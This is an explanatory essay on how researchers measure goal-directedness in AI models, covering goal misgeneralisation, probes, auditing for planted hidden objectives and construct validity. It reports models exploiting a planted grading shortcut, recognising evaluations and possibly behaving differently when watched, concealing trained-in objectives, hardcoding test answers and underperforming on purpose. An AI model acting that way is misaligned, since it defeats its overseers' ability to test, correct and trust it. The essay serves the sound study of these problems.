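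The Anthropic hot mess paper's main result is that errors become more random as models reason for longer. This could be because models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were still more random in attempts with more reasoning than usual than in attempts with less, even though accuracy was about the same in both groups. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation: a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. If so, the result depends partly on the questions.

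In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions and slightly more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

Consistent errors can have causes other than a goal. A thermostat that always heats the room to 23 degrees may be set to 20 but have a sensor that reads three degrees too low. RobertM makes this point in the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, about an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The smaller models made consistent errors because they got stuck, not because they were searching for a different point.

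RobertM also objects that a ratio hides how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost always right, but it counts as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is random. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. In a reply to the post, someone who worked on the research agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety. The measure is useful for predicting whether a failure will recur when somebody reruns the task, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has a goal.

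### When a model recognises the test

All three measures assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra on difficult problems and planted a second "flag", a string that would count as proof of success, in the software that ran the test. An earlier model, Sol, tried to exploit this shortcut in most runs, and Astra never did. But according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. Astra may have left the flag alone because it has no tendency to cheat, or because it inferred that it might be checked.

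Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, drew a similar conclusion from its own tests of Astra. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Apollo said the model recognised evaluations so often that low rates of misbehaviour did "not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

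Test recognition could distort GD in either direction. Requests to estimate the height of block c and to build a tower from five blocks are both obviously artificial. A model that worked hard on both because it recognised a test would score close to 1, even if it made less effort for ordinary users. If it recognised only the subtask as a test, it might work hard on that but make less effort on the tower, as it would in ordinary use, and its low score would be informative about its ordinary behaviour.

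Goal drift scores have a similar weakness. Menon and colleagues found explicit signs of test awareness in some of their transcripts. A model may ignore a stream of angry emails because it recognises them as part of an experiment. Its drift score would then be zero even if emails from real investors would have changed its behaviour.

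## Can a model's training or its internal workings reveal its goal?

A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, so researchers could look for its goal in its training or its inner workings. The model can't alter the record of how its developers trained it, and it may have less control over its internal activity than over its answers. Researchers also have an advantage over anyone who studies mice, because they know what the training rewarded and can read every number inside the network.

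### Labels from training

Xu and Rivera propose that a policy is more goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which give rewards in only a few situations. A driver paid only on arrival has to plan the whole route, whereas one paid at every junction can manage by looking one junction ahead.

They produce policies in three ways:

1. Choose a policy completely at random.
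2. Choose a random reward for every situation (a dense reward function) and find a nearly optimal policy for it.
3. Do the same with a sparse reward function.

A policy's score compares how likely two of these methods are to produce it, for example

G(π) = P(π | sparse rewards) / P(π | random choice)

Nobody can work through every reward function, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio. They generate equal numbers of policies with the two methods and train a classifier to tell which method produced which policy. If the classifier gives a probability c to sparse rewards, Bayes' rule leads to

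G(π) = c / (1 − c)

A policy with c = 0.8 therefore scores 4. The classifier is correct when it identifies the method that produced the policy, so that method is the ground truth.

In 10,000 simulated worlds with ten states each, rarely staying in the same state was the best sign that a policy was optimal for some reward. Optimal policies also tended to pass through states from which they could reach many others. Both features fit earlier research on when optimal policies seek power. But a classifier couldn't adequately separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, the distinction meant to capture planning ahead.

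It did better with a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 taxi policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and a neural network learned to separate them. They then changed 70 to 80 actions in some policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The scores hardly changed, although a taxi that drives in circles should score lower. It also made no difference when they replaced every action with a different one but kept the taxi stationary wherever it had been stationary before. The classifier had probably learned how often the taxi stays in one place.

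Xu and Rivera also tested the idea on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Training normally corrects a language model on every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They trained one copy this way on maths problems, and other copies with corrections on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier could tell the copies apart using their internal activity. It also correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of maths problems, so it hadn't just memorised the first set.

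But all these copies practised the same task, predicting the next token of a solution, and differed in how much of each text counted in training. Even a perfect classifier would reveal only how often a model received feedback. We would need a further argument to show that less frequent feedback makes a model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that to assume a certain kind of training makes policies goal-directed is to assume "the hypothesis that we are trying to test".

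### A mouse that runs to the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that the reward developers used to train a system, the obvious label for its goal, can be the wrong label. They trained a simulated mouse in thousands of different mazes, always with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner, though it could still find its way through mazes it had never seen. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

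The same thing happened in three other games:

| What training rewarded | What the researchers changed | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a coin, always at the right end of the level | Put the coin in random places | Ran to the right end and mostly ignored the coin |
| Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the yellow gem 89% of the time |
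| Opening chests, when chests outnumbered keys two to one | Made keys outnumber chests two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the coin game, CoinRun, a success rate can also wrongly suggest that a network is seeking the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a network with the usual training got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was in a new place, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and the network ran straight past coins.

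More varied training makes the reward a better guide to the network's goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and the network then went for coins wherever they were. The mouse, however, kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. A developer can't tell from the training record alone how much variety is enough, and has to watch the trained network in new situations.

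Nobody trained the mouse to want the corner, so the claim that the corner is its goal rests on its behaviour, which is ambiguous. To make the claim precise, Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and the agent description still predicts its moves better than the device description. They tested this on paths of known types in a small grid. The probability that a path came from an agent was above 99.9% for one that led competently to the goal's old location and about 7% for one that got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

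Training gives good evidence about what a system might be pursuing, since any goal it learned must have coincided with reward during training. But reaching the corner and reaching the cheese both coincided with reward, so this evidence can't show which one is the system's goal.

### Goals that researchers plant

Researchers can also train a goal into a model and ask investigators who don't know the goal to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. In another such test, investigators who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.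 Investigators can't repeat a test once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of discreet answers or with a method that also penalises confessions.

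The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It had 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. Ordinary chat was always available, and the table shows how some additional tools affected its overall success:

| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model suggesting many openings | 51.6% |
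| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text outside a chat, with a helper | 58.0% |

Tools that read a model's internal activity helped in some cases. In one version of a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI, the investigator found the scepticism in only 1 of 16 attempts by chat. It found it in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into features that people can label. Those features were about AI governance, so the investigator asked about that. But two of the prompting tools in the table found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. There the autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the investigator still didn't work out what the model was doing.

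A method that finds planted goals may not find goals that nobody planted, partly because success depended heavily on how the researchers planted them. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest group, which was trained on documents and examples of discreet answers, but only 22.2% of the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and with penalties for confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group, if any, resembles future models. They also warn that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network, so a goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find. However, an accidental goal might be easier to find if the model had not been trained to hide it, as these models were.

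The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a fault to find, so the success rate corresponds to the sensitivity of the prostate scan, and the benchmark has no equivalent of the men without cancer. An investigator that always guessed ten plausible faults would look better than it should, and could accuse a harmless model of all ten. This is a real danger, because models pushed toward honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads. The base model may also have faults of its own, and a correct guess about one of those would count as a failure.

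The researchers also may not have planted goals. They checked each model in 50 scenarios and found that it showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, which establishes a tendency to act in a certain way but not necessarily a goal. Another of the 14 models, which becomes "drastically more peppy" as a conversation goes on, may simply have a habit. Even the model meant to want users to become attached may have learned a warm style that happens to produce attachment, much as the mouse learned to go to the corner when its trainers wanted it to go to the cheese.

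Planted behaviours are therefore better for exposing bad methods than for confirming good ones. If a method can't find a behaviour that researchers planted, they have little reason to rely on it for goals that arose by accident. If it succeeds, that is some support for using it on goals that resemble the planted ones, but researchers have to argue for the resemblance separately.

### Three answers inside one game player

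Looking inside a network can turn up parts that imply different goals, as the CoinRun network shows. That network has an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. A researcher looking for the network's values would naturally start with the critic.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level, next to the wall where the coin always was in training. This suggests that the network values the wall. They then made the wall passable. If the actor had shared the critic's preference, it would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. It kept moving right in all 114 cases, while the critic's estimate fell.

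The training record therefore suggests that the goal is the coin, the critic suggests that it is the wall, and the actor suggests that it is moving right. Which part reveals "the" goal depends on what someone wants to predict. The actor is the better guide to where the network will run, but the critic would influence what the actor learned next if developers trained the network further.

### Reading a maze from a language model

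A language model has no component labelled as a critic, so researchers have to find out where it keeps relevant information. Arghal and colleagues did this for GPT-OSS-20B with probes, small classifiers that read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. They recorded the activity just before the model started to reason about its move, and trained a probe to identify whether each square contained a wall, open space, the model's own position or the marked square. The text map supplies the correct answers, so the probe's accuracy can be measured against ground truth.

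The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It found nearly all the marked squares but also gave several neighbouring squares the same label. Its best guesses for the marked square and the model's position were each less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes. It was worse at finding walls.

A linear probe reached only 39% in a setting where the non-linear probe reached 76%, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. But the probe's design may be enough to explain the gap. A linear probe adds one term for the model's activity and another for the square's coordinates, so any change in activity shifts the score for "marked square" equally for every square in the maze. Such a probe is badly suited to locating a marked square that is in the lower left of one maze and the upper right of another, regardless of how the model stores the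 information.

Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's mistakes make sense given its own imprecise map of the maze. For each move, they worked out the best options in the real maze and on the map decoded from the model. On average across the five maze sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze and don't show a lack of goal-directedness.

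This is an attractive way to separate ability from pursuit of a goal, because it doesn't require a separate test of ability. But the decoded map also makes correct moves look wrong. The following figures combine the reported rates and give shares of all moves:

| | Smallest mazes (7 × 7) | Largest mazes (15 × 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the maze, right on the map | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| Right in the maze, wrong on the map | 8.6% | 13.1% |

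In the largest mazes, the map explains about 13 mistakes in every 100 moves but makes about 13 good moves look like mistakes. In the smallest mazes, it creates far more apparent mistakes than it explains. Overall, the real maze predicts the model's moves better than the map meant to represent the model's beliefs.

Chance also accounts for some of the matches. In the densest mazes, where only one of the four moves is right, 37.4% of the model's wrong moves were right on the decoded map. Picking a direction at random would have matched 25% of them, so the effect is real but modest.

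Arghal and colleagues suspect that the map does badly because they had to pick a single square each for the model and its destination, which discards the blur. When they allowed three, five or ten candidates for each, the share of moves that were right for at least one combination rose above the share that were right in the real maze. But the share was bound to rise, because every extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as right. A fairer comparison would blur the real maze by the same amount.

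Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first move right only 41.5% of the time, but it did better on longer sequences, predicting all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Routes often run straight for several squares, and anyone who knew this could also beat random guessing, so the evidence for a plan is weaker than the ratio suggests. The model still seems to have some information about moves beyond the next one.

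### A key and a transplant

The probes detect what the model knows about the maze, which doesn't show that it is aiming for the marked square. A model told to stay away from that square would also have to know where it is, and a probe would probably find that location just as easily. The goal comes from the prompt, and the researchers assume that the model adopted it.

The useless key is a reason to question that assumption. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of them past a key that opened nothing, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the marked square less often than in identical mazes without a key (71.4% versus 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from text about games that keys bring progress, and that the prompt doesn't fully override this association. Langosco and colleagues' key collector learned something similar from its rewards.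 But the model may also treat the key as a reasonable precaution, since the prompt explained how keys and doors work. Nobody reported probing the model for the key's location, which might have shown whether it tracks the key as closely as the marked square.

To find out whether information causes behaviour, researchers have to change that information. Arghal and colleagues used pairs of small mazes that required different moves and differed in the position of the model or the marked square. They copied the model's internal activity from one maze into the other, a technique called activation patching. If the copied activity determines the move, the model should make the move that suits the maze the activity came from.

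A network processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers first copied one layer at a time. The move never changed in 456 attempts, including those at the layer and position where the probe had read the map most clearly. Copying all the layers at once, either on the text of the maze or just before the answer, did change the move. In a control where both mazes called for the same move, copying never changed it.

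The control rules out simple damage to the model. But replacing every layer's activity on the text of the maze comes close to showing the model a different maze, so a different move is hardly surprising. Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information is spread across layers, which would explain why changing one layer has no effect. The model may also not use the information where the probe finds it, since a probe can pick up a by-product of the model's processing that doesn't affect its moves.

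### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, tested whether a network's goal can be read from its internal workings. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups separable by a straight line. They then used other classifiers to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both a linear and a non-linear classifier did no better than chance once they had enough examples. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network.

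Such a failure can happen because networks with different weights can compute the same function. In a network with two linear layers, if the first layer multiplies its input by 2 and the second by 3, the output is 6 times the input. Layers that multiply by 3 and 2, or by −2 and −3, give the same result. Larger networks allow many more variations. Ten units in the middle of a network can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders without changing what the network does. A classifier given only the raw weights has to learn that all these versions are equivalent, and a thousand examples may not be enough.

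The networks still contain information about their task. Running each one on labelled points from both tasks and checking which points it sorts correctly would identify its task, unless the same line happened to solve both. So the experiment shows that two particular classifiers couldn't extract the task from raw weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the failure may be due to the classifiers.

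The result also doesn't contradict the probes in language models. Arghal and colleagues read activity, which reflects what a network is doing with a particular input. They read it from a single model, so each number had the same role in every maze. Xu and Rivera compared copies that all started from the same Llama model, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard's networks didn't share a starting point. It also isn't obvious that Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment tests for goals, since few people would say that a network that sorts points has one. The experiment does give good reason to expect a probe made for one network to fail on an unrelated one.

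### The same goal from different mechanisms

Very different mechanisms can produce the same goal, which philosophers call multiple realisability. One mouse may find cheese by smell and another by memory. A neuroscientist who learned to recognise cheese-seeking from the first mouse's smell system would miss it in the second. A single mouse may also use both methods, so silencing one wouldn't show that the mouse no longer wanted cheese. Similarly, a probe's failure to find a goal in a language model is weak evidence that the goal is absent.

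Researchers who search a model for a representation of its goal, such as "cheese", may also miss a mechanism that tracks progress instead. Rajcic and Søgaard cite recordings from mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task, with no need for an explicit representation of the goal. One of Arghal and colleagues' probes comes closer to detecting such a mechanism, since it estimated how many steps the model had left, with an average error of about three.

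A more philosophical objection comes from externalism, the view that what a goal is about depends partly on the world outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They also mention an astronaut who thinks she is heading to the Evening Star and is in fact heading to Venus. In both cases, a complete description of what goes on inside the mouse or the astronaut would leave out part of the goal.

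Suppose one network is trained on yellow lines, as in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, and another on yellow gems, and both end up with the same weights and simply follow yellow. An externalist could say that the first is looking for lines and the second for gems, because those are what shaped them, even though inspecting the weights could not reveal the difference.

This limits what internal evidence can establish, but for safety a goal's effects again matter more than its origin. A developer who discovers that a network follows yellow can predict that it will run to a yellow gem, whatever its history. The outside world matters more in practice when a goal involves facts the network can't access. An assistant that tries to please "the user" will serve whoever is typing, and probing the network can't establish whether that person owns the account.

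### What interpretability tools can read

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, now has more modest aims. Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team had long hoped to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. According to Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

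Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Researchers who rely on written reasoning to judge what a model was trying to do will therefore miss more. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier than fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

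Some tools read out the concepts a model is using partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, called the J++ lens. The earlier version averaged over many positions in a text, including some that contributed mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar patterns of activity and largely discards the groups that give poor readings, and it more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

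Like Arghal and colleagues' probes, a tool of this kind detects what a model is representing, and a model can represent a coin without having it as a goal. But some disputes about goals depend on what a model was representing when it acted. GPT-6 Astra may have left the planted flag alone out of honesty or because it represented the situation as a possible test. If a reliable reading showed no trace of a test in Astra's processing, the second explanation would become much less likely, though the reading would not directly reveal Astra's goal.

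## Do the measures agree, and can they be validated without a ground truth?

No current tool can read a goal directly from a model, so researchers have to rely on imperfect measures and hope they agree. The example of the mouse with a cold shows that these measures can disagree even when the observer knows everything relevant about the animal.

### One mouse, four scores

This mouse smells the cheese's direction correctly 80% of the time and always follows its nose. With rewards of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, its expected utility is 0.6.

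The mouse's MEG depends on which information the modeller connects to its choice. If the modeller uses the cheese's location, the mouse scores 0.19, because it goes the wrong way in one run out of five. If the modeller uses the smell, the mouse scores the maximum of 0.69, because its choice is perfectly predictable and always the best one given what it smells. Both models are legitimate. MacDermott and colleagues use the location in their simplest example and the smell in another, where the mouse walks along a longer row of squares.

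The mouse's GD is 1.0 if the researcher sets its ability by its nose, and 0.6 if the researcher assumes perfect ability. The half-hearted mouse, which has a perfect nose but follows it only 80% of the time, makes a useful comparison:

| | MEG, given the location | MEG, given the smell | GD, ability set by the nose | GD, perfect ability assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse with a cold | 0.19 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
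| Half-hearted mouse | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Whether the researcher takes the nose into account matters more here than whether the researcher uses MEG or GD. A short formula explains why. If the nose is right in a share n of runs and the mouse follows it in a share f, then

expected utility = (2n − 1)(2f − 1)

Setting ability by the nose means dividing by 2n − 1, which leaves a GD of 2f − 1. MEG given the smell also depends only on f, as long as the nose is better than chance. These two scores therefore rank such mice in the same order, provided each mouse follows its nose at least half the time. The other two scores depend on both how good the nose is and how often the mouse follows it.

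This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one mouse always follows a nose that is right 70% of the time, and another follows a perfect nose 90% of the time. Given the location, MEG is 0.08 for the first mouse and 0.37 for the second. GD with ability set by the nose is 1.0 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

Everitt and colleagues list MEG among the approaches that equate goal-directedness with performance and ignore differences in ability. That criticism is fair when MEG is measured given the location, but not when it is measured given the smell. For a language model, the equivalent of the smell is the information the model has picked up, which is hard to determine. Arghal and colleagues made one attempt by decoding a map of the maze from the model's activity.

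MEG and GD can still differ when both take the nose into account. A mouse that always does the opposite of what its nose indicates has a GD of −1 and a MEG of 0.69. If the nose is completely blocked, no policy beats chance, so MEG is 0 and GD is undefined (zero divided by zero).

Two mice with colds both follow their noses, one out of fixed routine and the other because it has learned that doing so brings cheese. They tie on all four scores. Then a fan blows the scent toward the wrong end, so their noses are right in only 20% of runs. The first mouse keeps following its nose and usually misses the cheese, while the second learns to go the other way and gets the cheese 80% of the time. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, only the second is an agent. GD recalculated with the fan on also distinguishes them, giving −1 for the first and 1 for the second, but MEG given the smell is still 0.69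 for both unless the researcher uses the signed version.

### Comparisons on real models

In the main comparison on language models, Everitt and colleagues checked GD against two simpler signs of persistence. In the falling-tower test, a model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses once it reaches a preset height. The model can then give up or start again. The average height each model achieved ranked the models in much the same order as GD did, except for the three Gemini models.

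The measurement-count test resembles tasks in which people have to do more work for each successive reward. A model estimating a block's height can always take another reading, but the tenth is less likely to change its estimate than the second. The median number of readings ranked the models much as GD did, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the mean matched GD much less closely. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the count can't distinguish deliberate persistence from habit.

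The agreement is encouraging, but eight models are very few. Everitt and colleagues judged agreement by whether their charts rose from left to right. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Without the three Gemini models, the correlation would be significant only if the measures ranked the other five identically.

The count also raises a problem for GD, because a model's ability score depends partly on how many readings it took. If the count does measure goal-directedness, then of two models that build equally high towers, the more goal-directed one gets the lower GD. This can't explain the agreement they found, because they ranked the models mainly by GD on the puzzle with blocks of known height, which involves no measuring.

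Arghal and colleagues come closest to comparing a behavioural measure with an internal one, by scoring the same moves against both the real maze and the decoded map. Their averages imply that the two methods agree on roughly 90% of moves in the smallest mazes and 74% in the largest. This is only slightly better than the 88% and 66% or so expected by chance, which are high because most moves are correct by either method. They also tested only one model, so their results can't show whether internal and behavioural measures would rank several models alike.

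Nobody seems to have calculated MEG and GD for the same language model, or checked whether models with a high GD also change course when their goal loses its value. Nobody seems to have applied MEG and Orseau and colleagues' agent-or-device formula to the same paths either, although both teams worked with small grids. Everitt and colleagues' tower task would be a good place to start, because the researchers have a record of every reading a model received, and those readings play the same role as the smell.

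### What agreement could establish

Psychologists have long had to validate tests of properties, such as anxiety, that no single criterion adequately defines. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to do it.

In their example, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies can help to decide between the two. Anxiety becomes more likely if the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly people think during painful electric shocks (0.55), and ambition becomes less likely if the scores barely correlate with career aims.

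Cronbach and Meehl define a nomological network as a set of laws that link a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. A network for goal-directedness might predict that systems with high scores start again after setbacks, find new routes when someone blocks the old one, and stop when the goal loses its value. If one of these predictions fails, the fault may lie in the test that produced the scores, the test of the predicted behavior, or the idea of goal-directedness itself.

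People who use different networks can't validate a test for one another. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open attacks on others and another who also counts repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the psychologist with the broader definition that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it doesn't.

Research on AI agents has the same problem. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes goal-directed behaviour as an agent's ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. A weak model that builds poor towers with full effort is fully goal-directed by Everitt and colleagues' definition, but by this one it would presumably be less goal-directed than a stronger model that doesn't make the effort to measure twice. More data about towers would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what goal-directedness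 means.

Researchers who do share a definition can look for two patterns. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of the same construct should correlate (convergent validity), and that they should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other constructs (discriminant validity). Suppose a team scores thirty models on goal-directedness and ability, in both block towers and mazes. Goal-directedness in towers should correlate more strongly with goal-directedness in mazes than with ability in towers. If it doesn't, the tower scores may reflect the task more than goal-directedness.

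Everitt and colleagues have some evidence of both kinds, since their models ranked similarly across tasks and ability was not strongly related to goal-directedness. But they ran every task, including the two persistence tests, in the same blocks environment, so the rankings may be consistent only there.

Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put limits on a test's validity. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity by definition doesn't involve such knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the scores is unrelated to creativity. Researchers could do the same for GD by correlating GD scores with separate tests of ability across many models.

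Another way to test a measure is to deliberately change the property it is meant to track. Everitt and colleagues did this with encouraging and discouraging prompts. The effect on GD supports reading it as effort, although the prompts may also have changed how the model interpreted the task.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats how well a test predicts future performance as part of construct validity. This may be the most valuable check for a developer. If a model's GD on ten-minute tasks didn't predict whether the model would keep following its instructions for a week, few people would care how well that GD correlated with results from other ten-minute tests.

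### Does the property have to exist?

Correlations between tests can be misleading when many properties improve together. Newer language models tend to be more capable, more obedient and more persistent than older ones, so tests of these three properties could correlate even if each test measured something different.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, therefore propose a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests designed specifically for AI, builds on this definition.

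The mouse example shows what the causal condition adds. The mouse's readiness to follow its nose exists, and an experimenter could change it. Curing the mouse's cold would leave that readiness unchanged but raise its MEG given the location from 0.19 to 0.69. GD with ability set by the nose would stay at 1.0. So the MEG score isn't a clean measure of readiness, however well the two correlate in healthy mice.

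The attribute is much harder to identify in a language model. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this a serious objection to Borsboom and colleagues' account. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute rather than just behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Interpretability researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben points out a problem with equating the attribute with the behaviour, which is that behaviour on one task generally doesn't cause behaviour on another. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, which can give a construct meaning without settling whether it exists inside the model.

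Rajcic and Søgaard, who hold that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, would probably say it fails the first condition. But how much this matters depends on what a researcher claims. MEG measures how well a goal predicts a set of choices, and a goal can predict choices well without any hidden attribute. Everitt and colleagues go further and suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of models and somewhat independent of the task. That sounds like a claim about a common cause, which researchers could test by training a model to persist at building towers and then checking whether it also persists in mazes. If its scores rose only for towers, the case for a general property would be much weaker.

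Freiesleben also notes that a language model can take hundreds of tests, whereas in psychology it is hard to test the same people on many constructs. But researchers lack a large number of unrelated models. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, found that nearly all of the 30 AI agents they documented relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Thirty agents built on so few model families provide much less evidence for a correlation than thirty unrelated agents would.

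### How thermometers outgrew the sense of touch

Cronbach and Meehl's best example of progress without a reliable standard is temperature. People began with the observation that some objects feel hotter than others. They then found that the length of a column of mercury, though not an obvious measure of hotness, went with how hot things felt, and that different observers read it the same way. It also revealed regularities that touch had missed. Samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rises almost in a straight line with the reading. By the time the theory of moving molecules explained why mercury expands with heat, nobody used touch to check a thermometer.

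Intuitions about goals could serve as a first check on these measures, as touch did for thermometers. The results of Orseau and colleagues' formula already match most people's judgments about which simulated triangles are heading for a balloon. Researchers who fix the same causal model and goal also get the same maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) from the same data, but regularities like those found for temperature are still missing.

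Even two good instruments can disagree between fixed points, as thermometers filled with different liquids may do. For a mouse with a perfect nose, MEG and GD agree at both ends of the scale but not in the middle:

| How often the mouse follows its nose | GD | MEG as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

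Anyone can convert one column into the other, so neither is wrong. One scale is better than another if it makes other laws simpler. Suppose experimenters measured how many seeds it takes to tempt each mouse away from the cheese. If that number rose in proportion to GD across many kinds of maze, they would have a good reason to prefer GD's scale. No such law exists for mice or language models.

The history of intelligence testing suggests when to trust a measure over the judgements first used to validate it. Alfred Binet's test first gained credibility because its scores tended to match teachers' opinions. By 1955, as Cronbach and Meehl tell it, a psychologist who saw an IQ of 135 would trust the score over three teachers who called the child stupid. Measures of goal-directedness haven't earned that trust. If one of them gave a low score to a model that experienced users found relentless,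 the users' judgement would be the better guide until the measure had predicted things they couldn't.

Unlike mercury, a model can also be rewarded in training for producing a particular reading. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers could train models directly on a measure of goal-directedness. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar case, where coaching improves pupils' test scores. If their schoolwork improves too, the test may be valid, but if only the scores improve, it is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A model trained to take more measurements of wooden blocks might similarly get a higher score without becoming more persistent at anything else.

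### Three tests and no gold standard

Medical statisticians can estimate the accuracy of several tests when none is a gold standard. They use latent class analysis, in which they treat each patient's true condition as unknown and estimate the error rates that best explain how often the tests agree.

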